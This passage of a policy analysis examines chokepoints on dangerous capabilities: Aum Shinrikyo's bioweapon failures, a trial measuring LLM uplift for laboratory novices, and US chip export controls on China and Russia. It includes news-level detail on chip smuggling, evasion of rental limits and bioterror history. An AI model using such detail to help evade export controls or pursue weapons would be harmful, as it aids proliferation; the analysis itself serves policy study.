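Aum is a single, strange case. Some of its members went to Serbia to search Nikola Tesla's papers for an earthquake machine. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, argues that a paranoid and sometimes violent group, prone to fantasy, is badly suited to careful science. Danzig's team found that senior members exaggerated the progress of their projects to please Asahara, much as Iraqi engineers made Hussein Kamel the promises he wanted to hear. Bleek attributes Aum's failures to bungling about as much as to the difficulty of the task.

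Secrecy is another explanation, although it is hard to separate from a lack of skill. In an earlier article with the same main title as her book, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that hiding a programme restricts the spread of knowledge within it. If people learn a skill from colleagues, they will learn it slowly where colleagues can't talk freely or bring in an outsider, even under a saner leader than Asahara.

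Aum's chemical and biological weapons programmes had the same leader, money and need for secrecy, so internal politics cannot fully explain why only the chemical programme produced a working weapon. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tacit knowledge either, because Aum happened to have a suitable chemist and an unsuitable biologist, and one better biologist might have narrowed the gap.

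Bleek knows of only one other non-state attempt to make and spread a biological weapon of this type, the anthrax letters sent to American journalists and politicians in 2001, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at a US Army laboratory. He died before any trial, and some scientists doubt the case against him. If the FBI was right, one man with a career of laboratory practice and access to a state laboratory succeeded where a billion-dollar organisation had failed. This fits the argument about skill, but there are only two cases. It would also mean that a state programme can unintentionally give an individual the skill he needs.

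Rosenau and Danzig draw different lessons from Aum's record. Rosenau thinks it suggests that mass-casualty bioterrorism is much harder than many people had claimed. Danzig agrees that biological weapons are harder to make than chemical ones, but he gives more weight to the group's persistence in trying until something worked. He compares such groups to people playing Russian roulette, who pull the trigger on empty chambers until they reach a loaded one. He also expects the task to become easier, because chemical equipment is getting smaller and synthetic biology gives small teams new abilities. On his reading, lack of skill delays a persistent group, but only the police or its own collapse will stop it permanently.

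### AI advice for laboratory novices

AI could speed up this change. The definition of tacit knowledge covers both what nobody can put into words and what nobody has yet put into words. A chatbot can't give a beginner manual skill, but it might explain why an experiment failed, which the beginner would otherwise have to learn from an experienced colleague.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether help from a large language model makes a difference in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody taught them the methods or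 told them which materials to choose.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests, so the trial measured what the models could offer rather than what an ordinary customer would have received. Staff assessed the work without knowing which group it came from.

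The main measure was how many people completed the three tasks at the core of the process. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). We can learn little from a difference of one person. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, but even that fell just short of statistical significance.

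Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value of 1 would mean no effect, so AI could slightly reduce the chance of success, make no difference, or more than double it. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

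The researchers' model, which allows for some participants being better than others at everything, estimates only a 1.32-fold gain for the three core tasks together, again with an interval that includes no effect. Multiplying a 1.4-fold gain for each of three successive tasks would overstate the effect, giving about 2.7 times the chance of finishing (1.4³).

The trial was also too small for success rates this low. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is evidence against a very large benefit from these models but can't rule out a moderate one.

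Some findings support the tacit-knowledge explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows how a person handles equipment. The models often made mistakes when a task required exact specifications, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. However, more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, although the researchers had expected this task to require mentoring. Anyone with a laboratory and access to online videos may already be able to learn some skills that seem tacit.

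The trial doesn't show how much 2026 models would help. Most of it used models available in June 2025, and participants got OpenAI's GPT-5 only about two weeks before the end. Newer models may make fewer errors, and people may have become better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

The trial was also easier than a real project in some ways, because it split the process into separate tasks and gave participants a laboratory and materials, which a secret group would have to obtain for itself. But participants worked alone for eight weeks and couldn't study between sessions, whereas Aum had a team, science graduates and several years. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained users may get more out of AI because they can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. If so, the same models might help a group like Aum more than they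 helped the students.

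## China: a major state under chip export controls

Chinese laboratories train strong models, and China's largest companies can pay for almost any number of chips, but since October 2022 the United States has restricted which chips anyone may sell them. This is nearly the opposite of Aum Shinrikyo's problem, which was that it could buy equipment but lacked people who could use it. The Chinese case tests the second half of the intuition about chokepoints, that they leave a major state largely untouched.

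### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the rules. BIS has said the first two rounds were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make the advanced chips that matter most for military advantage.

The October 2022 rule covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast connections to other chips. It ended sales to China of Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data more slowly, so the rule didn't cover them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which tries to count every chip China has obtained by any means, estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s over the next year.

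In October 2023 BIS dropped the test of connection speed, which brought both chips under control. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that a new limit on performance density also stopped buyers from combining many smaller chips instead, and that the licence requirement now followed companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new rules. It had about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the H200, Nvidia's strongest chip of the same generation, but it could read its memory very quickly. Memory speed matters more for running a finished model than for training one, so the H20 was a good chip for serving users. By ChinaTalk's count, China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which have the combined arithmetic speed of only 224,000 H100s.

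The Trump administration blocked exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 by requiring a licence, then reversed the decision three months later. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one might call the restriction "a negotiating chip" in trade talks with China (Hawkins, 2025, *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China*). The Chinese government then restricted imports of the H20.

In December 2025 President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to China, with a 25% fee going to the US government. BIS put this into effect in January by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), the new policy covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is a chip's speed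 in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 scores about 15,800, the same as the H100. One licence condition, set out in the Federal Register, caps shipments of a chip to China at half the number shipped to US customers.

These rules dealt mainly with chips for China and Chinese companies, although the October 2023 round also required licences for sales to many other countries, including Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that required licences almost everywhere, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce it. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that, as a result, companies in Singapore and elsewhere could buy advanced chips without a licence, fill data centres with them and rent the computing power to Chinese customers.

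An interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close that gap. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients with US headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates now faces a similar requirement. The rule also restricts chip sales to data centres outside the United States that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

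### Where China's computing power comes from

ChinaTalk divides China's compute into four sources. The article appeared in spring 2026 and mostly counts chips sold by the end of 2025.

| Source | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
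| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had supplied worldwide, and less than twice what OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025. A companion article reached nearly the same total by starting from the needs of Chinese models instead of from chip sales. A Chinese government speech, which a reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to, provides a rough check. It put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million total for the first three rows of the table.

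Nearly all the legal imports date from before the H20 restriction, because the H200 licences have so far added very little. Records released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee in November 2026 show that chip companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and that BIS approved 879,868 (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*). Tencent's share was 150,000 and Alibaba's 75,000. Each of these chips is equivalent to at least one H100, so delivering all of them would have nearly tripled China's legal imports.

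But a licence only permits a sale, and in May none of the H200s had arrived. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to Shepardson and Freifeld. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports Nvidia's statement that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes, and that the company has since stopped shipping H200s to China. Counting the approved chips as imports would overstate China's compute by almost a third.

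Renting is the largest source in the table and the hardest to measure. ChinaTalk's estimate depends heavily on a few big sites in Southeast Asia, above all one in Johor, Malaysia, that serves TikTok's owner ByteDance. These sites have newer chips than China can legally import. Renting them appeared to be lawful, because BIS had advised that a company that provides computing capacity ships nothing to the user and so falls outside export rules. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (WilmerHale, 2026) quotes that advice and describes the new rule as a significant exception to it.

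Distance seems unlikely to stop a Chinese company from training a large model on rented chips at a single large site abroad. During training, the chips exchange data constantly with one another but only occasionally with the customer, so it matters little whether the customer is in Johor or Beijing. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but that delay is a bigger problem for a company that rents small clusters in several countries and tries to use them as one. In July 2026 a White House official, Michael Kratsios, alleged that the Chinese company Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*. If he is right, rented chips have already been used to train one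 of China's strongest models.

### Huawei and the memory problem

Huawei supplies more than three-quarters of China's domestically made AI compute. ChinaTalk counts about 600,000 of its Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the newer 910C, together equivalent to about 700,000 H100s. Alibaba's chip unit is second, with the equivalent of about 70,000 H100s. These conversions use manufacturers' advertised speeds, and outsiders have done little testing of how the chips perform in practice.

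On paper, Huawei's 910C chip does about three-quarters of the work of Nvidia's H100. Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them, which it can do as long as it has enough chips and electricity. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) quotes a press report that White House officials judged Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system to perform as well as Nvidia's NVL72. Huawei's system uses 384 chips and Nvidia's uses 72, so Huawei needed more than five times as many.

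A factory can't turn its processors into finished AI chips without high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that sit next to the processor and feed it data. None of the three main suppliers of this memory is Chinese. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that BIS put it under export control in December 2024, after earlier rules had concentrated on processors. Chinese chipmakers can use up existing stocks, obtain the memory illegally or learn to make it, and learning to make it would weaken the control permanently.

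Published figures make it hard to tell how tightly memory limits Huawei's output. The report the committee quotes also mentions an estimate that Huawei's capacity to make the 910C would reach "a few million" in 2026. Even two million would be equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s, over twice everything Huawei had supplied before. But the capacity estimate may count only the processors a factory could make, so actual output could be far lower if memory runs short.

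### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total compute excluding rented chips, or a little under a quarter if that total includes ChinaTalk's figure for renting.

Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling into China in two ways, from the chips leaving the legal supply chain and from those reaching buyers in China. For the first estimate, it added up public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Its median assumption is that investigators and journalists have found a quarter of the smuggling. The resulting estimate is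 about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

In its other simulation, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. It assumed between 38 and 150 dealers for 2024 and, for most of the period, between about 200 and 12,000 chips per dealer a year. It added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The result is about 700,000 chips, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The published estimate is a weighted average of the two simulations and gives more weight to the one based on allegations, which uses firmer numbers.

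The result depends heavily on the assumption about detection. Epoch AI's main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, though a note puts the upper limit at 60%. It chose 25% by drawing on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, where investigators who catch one offence can often uncover earlier ones. The analogy is reasonable, but that research does not measure chip smuggling.

Other estimates are of similar size. A study for the think tank CNAS put smuggling in 2024 at about 140,000 chips, with a range from roughly 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk's total for the whole period is 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers handled more of the newest and fastest chips. The estimates are not fully independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method. New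 information can also change the estimates substantially. One criminal case raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

That case concerns Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with it, including a co-founder, over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. According to the indictment, the servers went to a front company in Southeast Asia that could not have used so many, and most then went on to China through brokers. The prosecutors specifically allege that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. GZERO Media (2026) reports that the smugglers also allegedly set up dummy servers to deceive inspectors and used a hairdryer to remove serial-number labels.

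Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the other large case, though the evidence is more indirect. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by late 2025, but Nvidia found about 86,000 when it inventoried the company's sites. Nobody has publicly accounted for the other 50,000, and Epoch AI's simulation includes the possibility that none went to China. US authorities began investigating in 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal inquiry. In November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List. According to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), this means the department will presume against any licence to supply the company. The listing is an administrative measure based on risk and does not establish guilt.

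Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had long said there was no evidence of smuggling. In December 2026 he told a Senate committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026). He added that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed. The company was still looking into it, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

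The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for about 250,000 of the roughly 280,000 H100-equivalents allegedly diverted in Epoch AI's list. No court had decided either case when Epoch AI compiled the list. A smaller case, against a company called Hao Global, ended in a plea deal that covers 1,776 H100s. Reporters have also spoken to dealers and seen the chips on sale in China, where selling them is legal. It therefore seems clear that smuggling took place on a large scale, but the amount is much less certain.

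Smuggling makes chips more expensive. Epoch AI says that resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one deal it lists, chips that the manufacturer would sell for $50 million went for $103 million, and in another, $180 million worth went for $230 million. Buyers also lose the manufacturer's support, and according to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how well other engineers can keep large clusters of Nvidia chips running without it. These costs and inconveniences are not enough to make a company like Alibaba give up.

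### Whom the 2026 rule affects

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts this limit into 758 H100s, or 334 of the newer B200s. The same limit applies to companies from Russia, Iran and the other countries under a US arms embargo.

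Dividing the limit of 12 million TPP by 16 bits gives 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷. At 40% utilisation, that allows 7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds, or about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company that stayed at the limit would need just over two years for a training run of that size. A run the size of Grok 4's would take more than 50 years, which is too slow for any laboratory to compete at the frontier.

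The limit of 758 H100s is far more than a small actor could afford. At $2 an hour each, that many chips cost about $13 million a year. A criminal group with $1 million could rent only 57 for a year, and an individual with $10,000 couldn't rent even one for that long. The fine-tuning example in the first section, at around 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, would take a cluster at the limit about 45 minutes. Small users can also rent chips inside the United States, since chips that stay in the country aren't exported. The rule doesn't apply to a fraudster in a country without an arms embargo.

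BIS chose not to restrict small users, which keeps the paperwork manageable, but some small Chinese firms may still be affected. If the 12 million TPP figure covers all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined, as the wording in some legal summaries suggests, a firm that rents ten chips could lose its supplier because of what other customers rent.

Large users have some ways around the rule. A company could perhaps rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers, which would help it run experiments and serve users but not train one very large model. Splitting a training run between two connected sites wouldn't avoid the rule, because BIS counts data centres together if they are linked closely enough to work as one. The rule also exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose which videos to show, and a supplier may find it hard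 to confirm that a customer uses the chips for nothing else.

Enforcement relies on chip suppliers, which must obtain evidence of how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre refuses to provide it, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Nvidia has already responded by telling its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to GZERO Media.

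The rule may not survive in its present form. BIS had supported a bill that would give it power over remote access, which suggests it doubted whether existing law was enough. It now also claims that the 2023 rule already forbade exports to data centres where a Chinese company used more than half the computing power, and it has invited companies that read the rule otherwise to report themselves. Companies that relied on the earlier advice have good reason to challenge this in court. If the rule holds, it threatens the largest of China's four sources of compute, but there has been no time to measure its effect.

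### How far the controls have held China back

Chinese developers have stayed fairly close to American ones. Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months. This comparison predates Kimi K3 and the strongest American models of 2026, so the current gap may be different.

A seven-month gap is smaller than one would expect from the difference in computing power. Kembery cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months. At that rate, it falls by about 44% in seven months, so a Chinese laboratory seven months behind the leaders would still need more than half the compute they had used. Yet all of China's companies, universities and government bodies together have less than twice as much compute as OpenAI. Chinese laboratories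 probably narrow the gap by using their chips well and learning from American models. They may also use a larger share of their chips for training and serve fewer users. In that case, the controls limit how widely China can use AI more than they limit the quality of its best model.

Huang has called the controls a "failure" that helped Huawei become Nvidia's main Chinese rival. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, concluded that the United States should sell China good chips so that Chinese companies have less reason to develop their own. Free Malaysia Today's *Trump's green light for Nvidia chip sales to China* (2025) contrasts this with the view of Stewart Baker, a former National Security Agency official, who called it "a delusion" to think that H200 sales would keep China dependent and said China will build its own industry whatever the United States does.

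China's restriction of the H20 supports Baker, since a government that wanted to rely on American chips would probably not have restricted them. But that decision came after nearly three years of controls, which may have persuaded China not to depend on foreign suppliers. The controls also gave Huawei customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia, so they plausibly sped up Chinese production. They would have failed on that account only if the extra Chinese chips outweighed the American ones that China could not buy, which so far looks unlikely. All Chinese-made chips come to about 900,000 H100-equivalents over several years, whereas American companies applied to sell China 3.4 million chips in six months. Some of those applications may have overlapped, because Nvidia and AMD both sought licences for the same customers. Even if half did, the remaining demand would be nearly double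 what China's own chipmakers had supplied.

Supporters of the controls can use the same numbers to argue that China would have drawn level or moved ahead without them. China would probably be closer, since it has skilled developers, companies that will pay double for smuggled hardware, and a gap of only seven months to close. It is harder to defend the claim that China would be ahead. It was already behind in 2023, when its companies could still buy the H800 and had only recently lost access to the A100. Factories also had a limited number of chips to sell, and American companies would have bid for them too. The size of the lag doesn't show how much the controls contribute to it, because it has several causes and nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls.

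The controls therefore delay and burden China but do not exclude it. They probably account for some part of the seven months. They also leave Chinese industry with more expensive chips, weaker substitutes and a need to use other people's data centres. Pakistan's purchases for its nuclear programme in the 1970s and 1980s followed much the same pattern, though Pakistan had to hide a single weapons project, while China has to supply a whole commercial sector.

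The shortage also limits the Chinese government less than it limits Chinese companies. By the arithmetic in the first section, a $100 million training run, more than three times the size of GPT-4's, takes about 23,000 H100s for 90 days. That is under 4% of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips alone. Those chips are spread among many owners, but if the government badly wanted such a model for its military or intelligence services, it could requisition or buy the chips it needed and leave companies without.

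## Russia, Iran and North Korea: sanctioned states without advanced chip industries

The governments of Russia, Iran and North Korea have far fewer chips to requisition than China's does. They have a state's legal cover and can take their time, but they face tighter export controls, and none of them can make an advanced chip. Russia is the richest of the three and has the strongest scientific tradition, yet it has not got past AI's chokepoints, which suggests that being a state is not enough.

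### Russia's computing power

Russia built the supercomputers it uses for AI training before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, with Nvidia chips that are now old, according to Bryanski's November 2026 Reuters report, *Kazakhstan boosts AI cooperation with Russia, which is hungry for advanced US chips*. Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine, said in 2021 that its three largest machines held about 3,800 A100s. Sber, the state-controlled bank that develops the GigaChat models, has disclosed about 700 A100s and 1,000 of the older V100s. By advertised speed, the two companies' chips are together equivalent to about 1,500 H100s. ChinaTalk estimates that China has the equivalent of 2.8 million.

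Sber probably has access to more chips than it has disclosed. The documentation for *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, its main model of mid-2026, describes training in an 8-bit number format that the A100's hardware does not support, which suggests that Sber used newer chips. The count would also miss any chips in military or intelligence facilities.

Russia can't replace Nvidia's chips with its own. It had two processor designers, MCST and Baikal Electronics, but both relied on TSMC, which stopped deliveries after the invasion of Ukraine. According to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*, more than 300,000 Baikal processors were stranded in Taiwan, and Chinese factories won't take over production because they fear American sanctions. Tom's Hardware reports that Russia aims to make chips at 65 nanometres by 2030, which leading manufacturers achieved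 around 2006. In October 2026 a government working group proposed allowing foreign graphics processors in critical infrastructure because there were no Russian ones, according to CNews' *Иностранные графические процессоры допустят к работе на критической инфраструктуре и госсистемах России* (2026).

Spending gives another rough measure. CNews' *В России за год продано серверов для ИИ на 60 миллиардов* (2026) cites an estimate that Russian customers spent 60 billion roubles, or about $800 million, on AI servers in 2025. Another estimate is 30 to 40 billion roubles. If all the money had gone on servers with eight H100s at $600,000 each, about twice the normal price, the two estimates would correspond to between 5,000 and 11,000 chips, fewer than the 23,000 needed for the $100 million training run in the first section.

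### Routes through other countries

Many of Russia's chips arrive by "parallel import", meaning someone buys them abroad and brings them in without the manufacturer's consent, but this has become harder. CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) cites a vendor for figures from a company called Kodik. They show such imports of AI servers falling from thousands in 2024 to dozens in 2026, while delivery times rose from two months to six. A vendor may have reasons to stress the shortage, so the figures deserve some caution.

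A better-documented shipment went to a supercomputer project at Moscow State University, which obtained Nvidia parts through a Chinese intermediary, according to UNITED24 Media, which cites the investigative outlet T-invariant. The procurement papers listed the parts under an invented brand, "SOLAR PEAK". The machine is worth at least $37.4 million, a large sum for a university but only a small part of what a frontier cluster costs.

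Chinese-made chips are an obvious substitute, but Chinese companies want them too. Sber's chief executive, German Gref, went to China in May 2026 to ask for the most advanced ones, and a person with knowledge of the talks told Reuters they were inconclusive. Tom's Hardware notes that Sber would have to queue behind ByteDance, which had ordered $5.6 billion worth of Huawei's chips, about seven times the higher estimate of what all of Russia spent on AI servers in 2025. VTB, another state bank, has begun a trial of Chinese graphics processors. One of its executives complained that they are difficult to find, test and import in industrial quantities, according to 24 Канал's *Навіть чіпи замінили на китайські*.

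Russian companies could also use chips located abroad. After Ukrainian drones targeted Russian data centres and supercomputers in 2026, President Putin signed a decree that lets companies use foreign data centres with the security services' approval. In neighbouring Kazakhstan, Freedom Holding plans to buy up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. At eight chips each, 300 servers would have roughly the computing power of 5,500 H100s, more than three times that of the machines Yandex and Sber have disclosed. But Freedom's owner has cut his business ties with Russia, and Sber and Yandex have not said whether they will move any work abroad. The US rule of November 2026 also limits how much computing power such a data centre could rent to Russian companies.

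### How Russian the Russian models are

T-Bank, a large private bank, openly built its model *T-pro-it-1.0* on Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The first stage of further training used 100 billion tokens of mostly Russian text. For a model with 32 billion weights, that takes about 1.9 × 10²² operations, or less than $30,000 of chip time. The bank says building on existing models saves up to 90% of the cost of training from scratch.

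Yandex started its Alice AI model from open-source weights and then ran a full training process on its own data, according to LLM Reference's *Alice AI Models by Yandex*.

Whether Sber trains its own models is disputed. *GigaChat Family* (2025), Sber's technical paper, says that the company trained its models from scratch. The Russia Program repeats reports that the leading Yandex and Sber models are based on Chinese ones, and argues that Russian companies can adapt models but cannot train large ones. GigaChat 3 Ultra follows the design of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, and is similar in size. It has 702 billion weights and uses 36 billion for each token, compared with DeepSeek V3's 671 billion and 37 billion. Some suspicion is therefore understandable, but DeepSeek published its design, so Sber could have copied it and still done its own training.

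Sber could have obtained enough computing power to train GigaChat 3 Ultra. SourceForge's *GigaChat 3 Ultra* puts the training data at 14 trillion tokens, and the hosting company immers.cloud puts it at more than 20 trillion. At six operations per active weight per token, that comes to 3 to 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. About 1,000 to 1,400 H100s could do this in 90 days, and the chips Sber has disclosed could do it in roughly eight months to a year. Sber has also published the base version and training checkpoints of GigaChat 3.5, which outsiders can examine. Sber's claim therefore seems plausible, and The Russia Program's stronger claim seems wrong at this scale. The run used less than a quarter of the compute of GPT-4's and under 1% of Grok 4's.

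Sber's own tests put GigaChat 3.5 Ultra close to DeepSeek V3.2 overall and well behind it on some difficult tasks.

| Test | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all Sber's tests | 60.1 | 61.0 |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 42.6 | 44.8 |
| Working in a computer terminal (Terminal-Bench 2) | 13.5 | 29.2 |
| Professional knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 75.7 | 81.1 |
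| Russian factual questions (RubQ) | 81.0 | 78.3 |

DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, seven months before GigaChat 3.5 appeared. If Chinese models trail American ones by another seven months, as Epoch AI found on average, Sber was then at least a year behind the frontier. This estimate is rough, and developers also test models differently. *Alibaba's Qwen 3.5* (Intelligibberish, 2026) reports that Alibaba claims a score of 76.4 on SWE-bench Verified for Qwen 3.5, released in February 2026, but Sber's set-up may well have given the model a lower score.

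Comparisons with American models make the Russian models look better but are less informative. GigaChat 3.5 won 62.9% of comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-5 on a Russian conversation test, but DeepSeek V3.2 won 63.6%, and GPT-5 was almost a year old. Yandex says that its smaller Alice model beat GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap model well below OpenAI's best, on 56% of business tasks, according to www1.ru's *Yandex challenges GPT* (2026). In November 2026 Sber released GigaChat 4 with open weights and claimed that it ranks among the world's best open models. Two months earlier, Gref and Yandex's Alexander Krainov had acknowledged that Russia lags behind China and the United States, according to BFM.ru's *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» признали отставание российской ИИ-отрасли от Китая и США* (2026).

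### What a few thousand chips can do

If Russia smuggled in 3,000 H100s and used them only for training, at 40% utilisation each chip would perform about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, and together they would perform about 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year. A training run the size of GPT-4's would take six and a half months, and one the size of Grok 4's would take nearly 14 years. If the project also included experiments and failed runs in the proportions that Denain and Wu found, even a GPT-4-scale project would take two to six years.

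Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. According to AI-Radar, GigaChat 3.1 Ultra fits on three servers, which normally means 24 chips. The same 3,000 chips could run 125 copies, and each copy can answer many people at once. A weapons laboratory with a few hundred scientists might need only one or two. Much of its other computing doesn't involve a language model, and the physicists in the Livermore experiment designed a bomb using 1960s computers. Smuggling can therefore supply all the computing such a laboratory wants while adding very little to the country's total.

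A popular public service needs more computing power. Sber says GigaChat has 19 million monthly users. If each needed as much computing power as an OpenAI user, Sber would have to run about 16,000 H100s. A smaller model or lighter use would reduce that number, but the chip shortage probably limits AI use across the Russian economy before it limits the laboratory.

### Why Russia is not a smaller China

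China makes AI chips that its developers can buy whatever the US government decides, and Russia doesn't.

Russian developers also have a smaller market, and they share it with foreign services. According to Коммерсантъ's *В ИИ все боты хороши*, the analytics company Digital Budget found that ChatGPT received 39.9% of Russian web visits to AI services from January to October 2025, although OpenAI doesn't offer it there. DeepSeek received 27.8%, and GigaChat and Alice together received 13%. Those figures leave out mobile apps, and Yandex disputes them. Another company, Mediascope, found that Alice reached more people than any rival. Either way, a Russian developer has fewer paying customers to cover the cost of training.

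Capital is also scarcer in Russia than in China or the United States. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, puts the value of Russia's stock market in 2020 at 45% of national output, compared with 80% in China and 195% in the United States. That hurts start-ups more than Sber, which earned about 1.6 trillion roubles (some $17 billion) in 2024. Sber could easily afford a $100 million training run, but has difficulty finding someone to sell it the chips.

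Many researchers have left Russia. Forsal's Polish article *Rosyjska odpowiedź na ChatGPT* describes an exodus of specialists after 2022 and notes that Russia ranked 31st in an international AI index, just ahead of Estonia. Some of those who left have done well elsewhere. For example, Nebius, which Yandex's founder Arkady Volozh set up in the Netherlands, has a multi-billion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with computing power.

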